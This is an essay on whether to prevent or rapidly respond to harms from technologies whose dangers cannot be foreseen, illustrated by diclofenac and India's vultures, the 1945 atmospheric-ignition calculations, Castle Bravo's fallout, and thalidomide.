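# Prevention and rapid response for technologies whose dangers cannot be foreseen

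## What deep opacity is, and the two ways of dealing with unforeseen danger

Governments and companies have two main ways to deal with the dangers of a new technology. They can try to prevent harm through bans, licences, restricted access or tests before release. Or they can let the technology go ahead, watch what happens, and move fast to contain any harm that appears. People have argued about this choice over nuclear weapons, medicines, industrial gases, genetic engineering, encryption and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The choice is hardest when a technology is deeply opaque, meaning even experts cannot work out beforehand what it might do or what others might use it for.

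The painkiller diclofenac turned out to be such a technology. Ciba-Geigy introduced it in 1973, and it became the most widely used drug of its class in the world. In the early 1990s the patent ran out, Indian firms began to sell cheap versions, and from 1994 farmers in India gave the drug to their cattle. Within a few years, more than 95 percent of India's vultures, which had once numbered perhaps 50 million, were gone. Frank and Sudarshan (2024) explain in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* that the birds fed on the carcasses of treated cattle, and even small residues of the drug made their kidneys fail. Nobody knew the cause at the time, and guesses ranged from an unknown disease to deliberate poisoning by Western countries. Researchers identified it only in 2004, and India banned the veterinary use of diclofenac in 2006.

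The loss of the vultures also harmed people. Vultures can strip a dead cow in 40 minutes, and without them carcasses rotted in the open or ended up in rivers, where they fed dogs and rats and fouled the water. Frank and Sudarshan compared districts that suited vultures with districts that never had, before and after 1994. Death rates in the vulture districts rose by 4.7 percent relative to the others, or about 104,000 extra deaths a year in a population of 430 million. The estimate relies on habitat maps, because nobody had counted the birds by district, and on death registers that miss roughly half of all deaths, which the two economists had to adjust for. The example holds even if the estimate is far off, because no chemist in 1973 could have listed rabies in India as a side effect.

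### Who is in the dark, and about what

The term "deep opacity" comes from a philosopher's work on privacy. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks the knowledge. In shallow opacity, the people affected by a system do not know what it does, but its owner does or could find out. For example, a bank's computer turns down a loan and the bank never tells the applicant why. In standard or "black box" opacity, the experts do not know either. A neural network, for instance, has learned patterns from data, and its programmers cannot explain how it got from input to output. In deep opacity, the experts could not know even in principle, whatever their skill or effort.

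Müller framed this for data analysis and AI, using the example of checking whether a dataset is anonymous before publishing it. An analyst can establish what a particular method reveals in that dataset, but not what methods invented later will reveal, or what will emerge when somebody combines the data with another collection. A person's nationality usually gives little away, but if it is rare in the dataset it may be enough to identify them. Data owners have released many databases that they believed were safe, and others have then found clever ways to identify the people in them.

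The same reasoning applies to drugs, microbes and machines, because their effects depend on what they later come into contact with. Diclofenac was harmless to people and cattle. The danger came from the combination of treated cattle, carcasses left in the open, and one genus of vulture that is extremely sensitive to the drug. Some other vultures, such as the North American turkey vulture, do not seem to share this sensitivity. Nobody had a reason to examine that combination until the birds were dying.

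Designers can sometimes limit a danger they cannot foresee. Müller describes differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to data or to a database's answers. In one version, each respondent tosses a coin to decide whether to answer a question truthfully or at random. With a large sample, the analyst still gets a good estimate for the population, but no individual's answer reveals the truth about that person. The designer does not have to foresee any particular attack, because the noise removes the information an attack would need. Honest researchers lose that information too, and many other attempts at prevention involve a similar loss.

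Cases also differ in what people don't know about a technology: how it works, what its side effects are, or how people will use it. Someone can know one of these without knowing the others. The bank doesn't know how its neural network works, but it knows what the network is for. Diclofenac had an unknown side effect. The nuclear tests of 1945 and 1954 might have had more violent ones, and physicists had to reason about physical effects that no one had seen. The environmental lawyer Edward Parson gives the example of smartphones, whose uses were unknown, in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016). Engineers understood the device, but it took years of mass ownership to learn what it would do to road safety or to the social lives of adolescents.

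Unintended harm is a much wider category than unexpected harm. Andrews (2024) points out in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness does not intend the drowsiness but expects it, and tells the patient not to drive. Ordinary safety rules can deal with expected effects like this. Deep opacity concerns only the effects that nobody expects.

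Hidden uses also raise the problem of dual use, where the same knowledge or tool can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Parson notes that when the harm depends on how people use a thing, a control on the thing itself is hard to enact and may hit the wrong target. Regulation therefore tends to target behaviour instead, but this means watching far more people, and enforcement soon raises civil liberties problems. Firearms are a familiar example, although their harmful use, unlike a hidden one, is already known.

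### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, is older than any of these works and contains the best-known statement of the problem. Collingridge started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know that the technology has or will have those effects, and they must be able to change it. The two conditions rarely hold at the same time.

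A technology is easy to change early on, when few people depend on it and little money has gone into it. But its effects on society hardly exist yet, so nobody can say what needs changing. Later the effects are plain to see, but by then, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were still open, and no one could foresee smog or leaded petrol. The damage is now well known, but cities, jobs and other industries have grown up around the car. This entrenchment is partly technical, because changing one developed technology means changing many others that depend on it, and partly political, because many people have an interest in keeping a technology that is widely used.

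Diclofenac fits only half of this pattern. Once researchers had found that it was killing vultures, India took two years to ban the veterinary drug, and farmers had an alternative in meloxicam, a painkiller that does not poison vultures. Entrenchment made diclofenac harder to remove, as farmers went on illegally using doses meant for humans, but it did not prevent the ban. The vultures died because the cause had gone unknown for the ten years before that.

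Writers on technology policy cite the dilemma constantly, but as Genus and Stirling complain, few engage with what Collingridge proposed to do about it. Collingridge thought that trying to predict better was hopeless and that society should make mistakes easier to undo. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out this idea, called corrigibility. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the damage is small and can soon be repaired. In practice, that means keeping several options open and preferring many small installations to a few huge ones that nobody can afford to abandon.

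The modern case for rapid response grew out of this idea, to which Croy has a serious objection. Corrigibility costs money for monitoring and spare options, and deciding how much to spend requires some idea of which mistakes are likely and how bad they would be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of a system to monitor air pollution from cars, because neither the foresight nor the instruments existed. If prediction is impossible, then so is setting a sensible budget for correcting errors. Collingridge's answer was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. That seems right for some choices, such as small units over large ones, but it does not help anyone decide which of many possible things to measure. Croy concludes, more mildly, that predictions are reliable to varying degrees, and that where little is known a society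 should at least keep some easily corrected options among those it develops.

Prediction still has defenders. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) lists two ways out of the dilemma: rules flexible enough to change as people learn more, and early attempts to predict the futures a technology might lead to.

### Why assessment in advance disappoints

From the 1970s onwards, governments tried to look ahead through formal technology assessments and environmental impact assessments. Parson judges that these rarely achieved what their founders hoped for, and that they drifted towards easier questions or became mere paperwork. On this account, the reason is that an innovation's benefits tend to be concrete, immediate and enjoyed by particular people, while its harms tend to be unexpected, late and spread over everyone. Assessors therefore have good evidence of the benefits and very little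 of the harms, and regulators end up reacting to products already on sale. Courts are no quicker, since a claimant usually has to show harm before a judge will act. Andrews finds this reactive habit morally unsatisfying but concedes that waiting for evidence wastes less effort on dangers that turn out to be trivial.

Parson does not think the position is hopeless, because effective control needs both knowledge and the capacity to act on it, and each varies from case to case. Many new technologies cause harm through familiar mechanisms. A novel engine still emits known gases, and even a disruptive invention does not change the chemical elements. Regulators have handled such risks fairly well, though usually late.

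Civil nuclear power is a more surprising success, since Collingridge thought it showed the dilemma at its worst. Engineers could not calculate every path to a meltdown. But there were few plants, competent organisations ran most of them, and almost everyone agreed that control should be strict, so the builders could add layers of safeguards without knowing exactly which failure each would stop. Parson compares the projected toll of the Chernobyl accident, about 4,000 early deaths from cancer and some 35 immediate deaths, with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. Parson admits that a few decades is a short record for judging rare disasters, and waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons remain less well controlled. Still, the case suggests that prevention can work under partial ignorance if there are few enough sites to guard.

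The worst-handled cases were often those in which scientists discovered that something already in wide use caused harm through a new mechanism, such as car exhaust forming smog in sunlight. Parson concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does. Diclofenac, which Parson's argument does not discuss, supports this conclusion rather well, because the drug was twenty years old but its mechanism of harm was new.

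For such dangers, Parson would have assessors speculate more freely about how people might want to use a capability. Parson would also have regulators step in earlier and more broadly than the evidence strictly supports, then tighten or loosen the rules as they learn. This would give a good deal of power to experts acting on guesswork, which Parson acknowledges would weaken democratic accountability.

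### Prevention, rapid response and resilience

Prevention means stopping a harmful event from starting. Rapid response means detecting a harmful event after it has started and containing it before it reaches an unacceptable scale. Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to absorb harm, adapt and recover, whatever the cause. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in its entry *Resilience*, defines the term slightly more broadly to include the ability to resist a hazard. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) treats prevention, response and resilience as successive layers of defence.

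In the vulture case, prevention would have meant refusing to license diclofenac for cattle until somebody had tested it on scavengers. Response would have meant noticing the dead birds, tracing the poison and withdrawing the drug while enough vultures were left. Resilience would have meant having another way to dispose of dead cattle. India had very few carcass incinerators, perhaps because vultures had disposed of the carcasses for free, as Frank and Sudarshan suggest. Incinerators would have saved human lives whatever had killed the vultures, but not the vultures themselves.

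Response has to satisfy a condition that prevention escapes. Call the time between the first detectable sign of a harm and the point at which its scale becomes unacceptable the response window. Response succeeds only if

*time to detect + time to decide + time to deploy a remedy < response window.*

Detection here includes finding the cause, at least well enough to know what to stop, and deployment runs until the remedy takes effect.

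Suppose, for illustration, that a faulty product has injured 10 people by the time anyone could notice a pattern, that the total doubles every 10 days, and that 10,240 injuries would be unacceptable. That total is ten doublings away, so the window for responding is 100 days. If investigators need 45 days to find the cause, officials take 20 to decide, and the recall takes 25, the response is complete after 90 days, with about 5,100 people hurt. If the cause is obscure and investigators need 60 days, the response takes 105 days and about 14,500 people are hurt. When harm grows exponentially, the length of the window depends far more on how fast the harm grows than on how much of it is acceptable. Accepting twice as many injuries would add only 10 days, whereas harm that doubled every 5 days would cut the window to 50.

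The vultures' real timetable was much worse. Field workers near Delhi recorded a collapse in nesting pairs in 1996, and by 2000 all three main species were classified as critically endangered, so the window for a response was roughly four years. Finding the cause took eight years and the decision took two more. Deployment was never fully completed, since surveys up to 2018 still found illegal use of the drug in livestock. Where damage is irreversible and nothing can be learned from it in time, even a quick diagnosis may be useless.

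### Not knowing what to forbid, and not knowing what to look for

Opacity slows the detection of harm as well as preventing people from foreseeing it, which weakens the case for waiting and responding. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci (2026), in *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, review four cases in which chemicals, including diclofenac, devastated wildlife, and find that the tests used at the time predicted none of them. About 350,000 chemicals are registered worldwide, and there are millions of species. Data on toxicity to aquatic life exist for about 11 percent of the chemicals registered in the European Union, and a standard assessment often covers one species of fish, one invertebrate and one plant.

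Watching the environment did little better. For decades, people in the Pacific Northwest of the United States saw coho salmon die in city streams after heavy rain. The cause was 6PPD-quinone, a substance that forms when ozone reacts with a preservative in car tyres. Routine tests missed the danger because the small fish that laboratories commonly use are at least a hundred times less sensitive to it, and people could not tell from the die-offs that tyres were responsible. People also notice when salmon and vultures die. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci argue that the short list of known disasters probably reflects how little anyone monitors other species.

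Opacity can also make it difficult to learn from a failure. Air-crash investigators reconstruct a cause from wreckage and flight recorders. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, argues that this kind of reconstruction becomes much harder when the failed process includes a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because investigators may never be confident which instructions or internal states produced the bad output.

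Neither a regulator deciding what to forbid beforehand nor a monitor deciding what to look for knows what the harm will be. Once harm begins, the monitor has a clue, such as a dead bird, and can start to trace the cause. The regulator must act without a clue, and can be sure of stopping an unknown harm only by restricting a great deal that is harmless or useful. The choice between the two strategies depends on whether the clue comes early enough to be worth waiting for, and on how much is lost by forbidding so broadly.

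## The nuclear tests of 1945 and 1954: calculating a danger nobody had seen

Some of the builders of the first atomic bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. No response could have contained that damage, so prevention depended on calculating the danger beforehand. In 1954, scientists at the same laboratory, Los Alamos in New Mexico, badly miscalculated the effects of a much larger bomb.

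### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. He thought the heat might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the surrounding air or water, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, told a superior about the concern and ordered calculations to check it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a remark attributed to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

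Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when heat drives them together very fast. A hot enough bomb would cause some fusion in the air next to it. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region would have to produce energy faster than it lost it. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and air is so transparent that the radiation escapes. The question therefore came down to a ratio:

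*safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production*

The fire can spread only if this falls below 1.

During the war, Emil Konopinski worked on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, recalled in 1991 that Konopinski had shown this to be "incredibly impossible", as quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* The first bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945 and did not ignite the atmosphere.

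Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946, so their report may not match exactly what the project relied on before Trinity. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version, they assumed that nuclei reacted every time they touched and that every reaction released the most energy it plausibly could. The air would still have lost more energy than it gained at every temperature, but the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then planned. Even then, the electrons would pass energy to the light around them and cool the air further.

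The physicists were less confident at the end of their report than at the start. They could not rule out some more complicated way for the air to burn, regretted the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and called for more work. Teller had already told a colleague, in October 1945, that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Later work made the case against a runaway reaction much stronger. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, calculated that even a bomb of 20 million megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT) could not ignite the oceans unless they held about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do.

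### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers counted on this reaction and assumed that lithium-7, which made up about 60 percent of the lithium according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, would contribute nothing. But a fast neutron also breaks lithium-7 apart into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium meant more fusion, and the neutrons from fusion split more of the bomb's uranium casing, whose fission supplied about 10 of the 15 megatons. The designers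 overlooked this second source of tritium even though tritium's value was already known. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) describes how Konopinski suggested it as a fuel at a meeting in Berkeley in July 1942.

Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. On Rongelap, an atoll about 110 miles from the blast, a white powder settled on houses, food and water, and children played in it. Many residents suffered nausea, burning skin and eyes, and later skin lesions and hair loss. Popular Mechanics' *How a U.S. Bomb Test Became a Nuclear Disaster* (2026) reports that the fallout also reached the 23 crew members of the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, one of whom later died. The people of Rongelap returned home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because the atoll was still contaminated.

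The number of deaths is disputed. The US National Cancer Institute has estimated that fallout from all American tests may account for up to 1.6 percent of cancers among Marshall Islanders alive between 1948 and 1970. Among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, it estimated the share at 55 percent.

*Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) disputes most accounts of the fallout disaster, which blame the lithium mistake. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which gave them some institutional interest in defending the test's planners, but they cite the original messages and measurements. Eleven days before the test, the designers told the scientists in charge that 15 megatons was unlikely but that safety planning should allow for it. The fallout would also have reached inhabited atolls at the predicted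 yield. Another test in the same series, at about 7 megatons, produced a cloud that rose nearly as high as Bravo's and spread 45 miles across within ten minutes.

On this account, the fatal mistake was about where the debris would go. Before the Mike hydrogen bomb test in 1952, planners had evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll. Afterward, scientists could account for only about 5 percent of Mike's debris, and some concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. For Bravo, the planners decided not to evacuate the nearby atolls, partly to save money. They expected dangerous fallout to come from a column 15 miles wide, but it came from a cloud about 100 miles wide. The fallout included coral grains several times the width of a human hair, which fell quickly while they were still highly radioactive.

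The response was slow too. The bomb exploded at 6.45 in the morning, and people on Rongelap noticed the powder at about 10. An automatic monitor on neighbouring Rongerik registered radiation at 13.18. Rongelap was evacuated two days after the blast. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders received excessive doses.

The lithium error made the explosion much larger and the fallout worse. But if Kunkle and Ristvet are right, a lesser-known mistake, drawing the wrong lesson from an earlier test, did more to harm the islanders.

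### Why one calculation held and the other failed

To show that the air would not ignite, the physicists only had to show that energy production could never overtake energy loss. They did not need to know the true reaction rate for nitrogen if the air still lost energy overall when they assumed a deliberately exaggerated rate. Bravo's designers, however, had to predict the actual yield, so they needed to include every reaction that mattered, and their prediction was too low because they left one out.

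The fallout planners were also cautious about their numbers, so such caution cannot fully explain the difference. They allowed for 12 hours of significant fallout when past experience suggested 6, included smaller particles than earlier studies had thought necessary, and widened the danger zone. These allowances failed because the planners based them all on the wrong source for the debris, and even doubling every number in a model may not account for something the model leaves out.

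The ignition report had some of the same weakness, since the physicists admitted that they might have missed another way for the air to burn. Bravo exceeded its predicted yield by a factor of 2.5, which is larger than the smallest safety factor in the 1946 report, 1.6. A similar mistake would not necessarily have ignited the atmosphere, because the factor of 1.6 already included exaggerated reaction rates and applied at a temperature that no planned bomb could produce in enough air. But it allowed only for errors in quantities the physicists had considered, and Bravo's designers had wrongly thought they could ignore a reaction.

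Bostrom and Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, both point out that it was lucky scientists made the mistake about lithium and not about the air. Bostrom uses the name "Castle Bravissimo" for an imagined history in which a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and the danger was as easy to overlook as lithium-7, so life on Earth would have ended in 1945.

Two calculations are too few to show how often such work goes wrong. The record is also biased, because if the ignition calculation had been wrong, nobody would have survived to record the error. Any list of calculations about the end of the world will therefore contain only successes. To judge how far to trust them, people have to look at mistakes that somebody survived. Bravo is useful evidence because leading scientists made the mistake even though they had good physics and clear reasons to be careful.

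### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, that is the chance if their argument is sound. The argument may be flawed, and the disaster may happen in that case too. The total risk is

*P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).*

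Suppose the argument gives one in a billion, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and leaves a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster if it is. Then

*0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,*

or about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If the experts refined their calculation and cut one in a billion to zero, the total would hardly change. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a dangerous black hole. A physicist who had studied the danger spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

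Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty should raise a risk estimate that is already close to zero, because the true risk could be much higher than the estimate but hardly any lower. For an ordinary risk of 10 percent, the correction would barely matter.

Their evidence on how often arguments fail is rough. One statistical model suggested that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though physics may have fewer errors than medicine. They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. They class Bravo as a failure of the model, because the physicists had an adequate theory of nuclear reactions but left out a reaction that mattered.

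They found a closer parallel in the safety case for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Physicists had argued in about 30 steps that the chance of it creating a destructive form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. After the machine had run for five years, two researchers did find a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without considering that nobody would have survived to observe its destruction. After correcting this, they still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not overturn the conclusion that the risk was very small.

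Ord and colleagues admit that the hardest number in the formula to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and the answer depends heavily on it. In their example they use one in a thousand, which gives a total risk of about one in a million. If they had used one in a million, the total would be only two in a billion. The result is an estimate based on guesses, not a measurement, and a critic can fairly say that someone who wants a high estimate can get one by guessing a high number.

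It is more useful for deciding what work to do next. A second argument that does not rely on the first can reduce the risk far more than checking the same calculation to more decimal places. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only one time in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are flawed is still one in a hundred, the extra risk falls from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. Real arguments usually share some theory or data, so the gain is smaller. Ord and colleagues also suggest that a separate team should try to prove the danger real, since people who want an experiment to go ahead may build a model that makes it look safe.

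### When the first error is final

Bravo was a disaster for the islanders, but the scientists survived and could learn from it, whereas nobody would have survived a test that ignited the atmosphere. Within a week, the scientists had produced a new fallout map that included the inhabited atolls. Public outcry over Bravo also contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

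Bostrom set out the strongest general argument for prevention in *Existential Risks* (2002). People normally learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but that method is useless against a disaster that would end humanity or permanently cripple its future, because there would be no chance to recover and try again. A society therefore has to act on dangers it has never experienced, and on evidence that would seem thin for an ordinary risk.

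Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors added an argument about repetition in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). Gamblers who lose everything cannot play again, however good the odds on later bets. If a technology carries a probability *p* of ruin each time someone uses it, the chance of ruin after *n* uses is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

A one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe per use adds up to about a 63 percent chance over a thousand uses. Each use may look worth its own small risk, even though the series as a whole will probably end in catastrophe. The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same and that each use is a fresh gamble. Neither was true of atmospheric ignition. The laws of physics either allowed it or did not, so repeating an identical test would have added little danger. The argument applies better to a long run of different experiments, each with its own hidden risk.

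Taking a risk even once can be a mistake when the possible harm is large enough. In discussing particle accelerators, Ord and colleagues count the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths, roughly the population at the time. A one-in-a-billion risk amounts to 6.5 expected deaths, and a one-in-100,000 risk to 65,000. Few research projects could justify 65,000 expected deaths, and neither figure includes the people who would never be born.

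Bostrom later called this kind of danger a Type-0 vulnerability, in which a technology carries a hidden risk so serious that discovering the technology leads by default to accidental devastation. The definition also requires that people would have gone ahead even if they had cooperated well, because they believed the benefits outweighed the risks. Bostrom uses this and several other dangers to support the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments gain far greater powers.

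The wartime bomb does not fit that definition neatly. Bostrom imagines that the physicists had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the air, and that another ten years of study would have settled the matter. They might still have tested the bomb because they feared Germany would get one first. In that case, better calculation would not have prevented the disaster. Prevention also requires that the people who see the danger can safely stop, and that their rivals stop too.

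### Whether anything new could pass the test

If a tiny chance of ruin is enough to stop a project, a critic can stop almost anything by inventing a story in which it ends the world. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which someone makes an absurd threat so large that even a minute chance of its being true seems to be reason enough to obey. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this objection while defending the principle that greater possible harm justifies action at a lower probability. It replies partly that one should look at who is raising the concern, and give much more weight to an engineer who knows the machine than to a stranger with a story. That helps in dismissing cranks, but early warnings can also come from outsiders, and experts may have a stake in going ahead.

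Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world, but nobody has a plausible mechanism by which it would, and *not* dropping the pencil might destroy the world just as easily, so the two imaginary risks cancel out. The argument is less convincing for a deeply opaque technology, where the lack of a known mechanism may only reflect how little anyone knows. Before 1942, for example, nobody had a mechanism for igniting the atmosphere.

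Taleb and his co-authors narrow the rule in another way. They reserve it for harm that can spread through a whole system without limit and leave local harm to ordinary risk management. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops but not to small-scale nuclear power. People can disagree about which harms spread, and many biologists reject the judgement on crops.

A more practical test is how far an experiment goes beyond anything that has already happened. Bostrom considers accidental devastation most plausible when a technology disturbs nature in a new way or creates unprecedented conditions. People have dropped countless pencils without disaster. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any accelerator can produce, which is good evidence that similar collisions are safe, once physicists have allowed for differences in speed and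 for survivorship bias. The first atomic bomb had no such record. This test suits deep opacity better than the pencil argument because it does not require anyone to list every possible mechanism of harm. However, it also flags many harmless novelties, and it does not determine how much delay or lost benefit is worth accepting to check them.

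## Thalidomide and the argument for learning from error

Medicine has found many of its drugs by trial and error, which would have been useless against a bomb that ignited the air. Researchers try new substances on mice, move the promising ones to people, and look for an explanation later, if at all. In *Intellectual Debt* (2022), the law scholar Jonathan Zittrain gives the example of modafinil, which keeps people awake by a mechanism that its leaflet lists as unknown. Aspirin dates from 1897, but according to Zittrain, no one explained how it works until 1995. *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks* (Scherer, 2017) adds that Edward Jenner was vaccinating people against smallpox in the 1790s, about a century before anyone discovered viruses.

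Zittrain calls this habit of taking the answer first and the explanation later "intellectual debt". It is often justified, since a life-saving drug is worth taking even if nobody understands how it works. Problems arise in untested situations, such as when a patient takes two drugs together. A thousand drugs make 499,500 possible pairs, and doctors discover many bad interactions only after the drugs are on sale. Scherer is more confident, arguing that thorough testing before sale would very likely expose any hidden danger. Governments now require such testing, largely because of thalidomide.

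### Four years on the market

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, under the name Contergan, in the autumn of 1957. It seemed to have no side effects and no dangerous dose, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The trials before launch were limited, and *The History of Thalidomide* notes that none was double-blind (a trial in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug). West Germany had no effective drug law, and people could buy thalidomide without a prescription, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Doctors found that it also relieved morning sickness and began recommending it to pregnant women. It eventually went on sale in 46 countries.

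Thalidomide damages an embryo if the mother takes it between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, according to Vargesson's *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (2015). More than 10,000 children, about 5,000 of them in West Germany, were born with shortened or missing limbs, damaged eyes and ears, or malformed hearts and kidneys. Up to 40 percent of the severely affected babies died.

Signs of thalidomide's dangers appeared early. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* recounts that the first known case was a girl born without ears in 1956, before the drug was on sale. Her father worked for Grünenthal and had given his wife free samples. A gynaecologist first warned the company about deformities in 1959, according to a timeline by the Associated Press (2012). In October of that year a neurologist diagnosed nerve damage in three patients who had taken the drug. *Socio-historical analysis of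 the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that Leslie Florence, a British doctor, then wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had tingling feet and hands, cramps and unsteadiness after months of use. Their symptoms eased when they stopped taking the pills. People still dispute what Grünenthal knew about the birth defects, and when.

Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, linked thalidomide to birth defects in 1961. He sent questionnaires to the parents of affected babies and to their doctors, and about 20 percent of the mothers reported taking thalidomide. When he asked the parents about thalidomide specifically, the figure rose to half. Perhaps many had not thought a common sleeping pill worth mentioning. An investigator who did not already suspect the drug would have had much weaker evidence from the same families.

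Lenz told Grünenthal of his suspicion on 15 November 1961 and announced it at a medical meeting on 20 November. The company withdrew the drug before the end of the month. In Australia, the obstetrician William McBride had independently made the same link, and he published it in the *Lancet* in December. Many countries had banned thalidomide by March 1962.

It therefore took four years to detect the cause in West Germany and less than two weeks to act on it. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because the damage occurred early in pregnancy but became visible only at birth, about eight months later. Suppose the number of exposed pregnancies was doubling every eight months. For every affected child already born, another would have been harmed but not yet born, and even an investigator who identified the cause from the first births would have been too late to help those unborn children.

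The doctors were lucky in one respect, because missing and shortened limbs are so rare that a cluster of cases alarmed people. If thalidomide had caused a common illness, Lenz might have had no visible epidemic to investigate.

### An examiner who asked for evidence

In 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the law at the time, a drug was approved automatically if the agency did not object within a fixed period. Kelsey had seen the reports of nerve damage and kept asking for more data, including evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company pressed for approval, but the application was still pending when Lenz made his warning public.

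Kelsey kept the drug off the market without predicting that it would cause missing limbs. She knew that it had one unexpected effect, and that the company wanted to sell it to pregnant women without having shown that it was safe for them. That was enough, because the burden of proof was on the company. Requiring sellers to prove safety can stop a harm that nobody has predicted, which makes such a rule well suited to deep opacity.

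The protection had a large gap, however, because Richardson-Merrell could distribute thalidomide for what it called clinical trials while Kelsey waited. It gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors. About 20,000 patients took them, including at least 207 pregnant women, 17 of whom later reported having deformed babies. The United States had more than three times West Germany's population, so at the West German rate roughly 16,000 children would have been affected. The outcome also depended a good deal on Kelsey's stubbornness. Helen Taussig, the cardiologist who publicised the disaster in America, was convinced that the American system would have approved thalidomide for wide use.

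Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to show that a drug was both safe and effective, submit plans for their trials, and keep records of who received the drug. The FDA also had to approve each drug before it could be sold, so a drug could no longer reach patients just because the review deadline had passed.

### Wildavsky's case against "trial without error"

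Refusing thalidomide did little harm to American patients, because they had other sedatives. But the rule that kept it off the market also delays drugs that would save lives, and nobody can identify the patients who die waiting. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky built a general theory on such losses.

Wildavsky contrasts "anticipation", or prevention, with "resilience", which he defines as the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared and to learn from them. Resilience in this sense includes rapid response as well as the ability to absorb harm. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy because people are bad at predicting what will go wrong.

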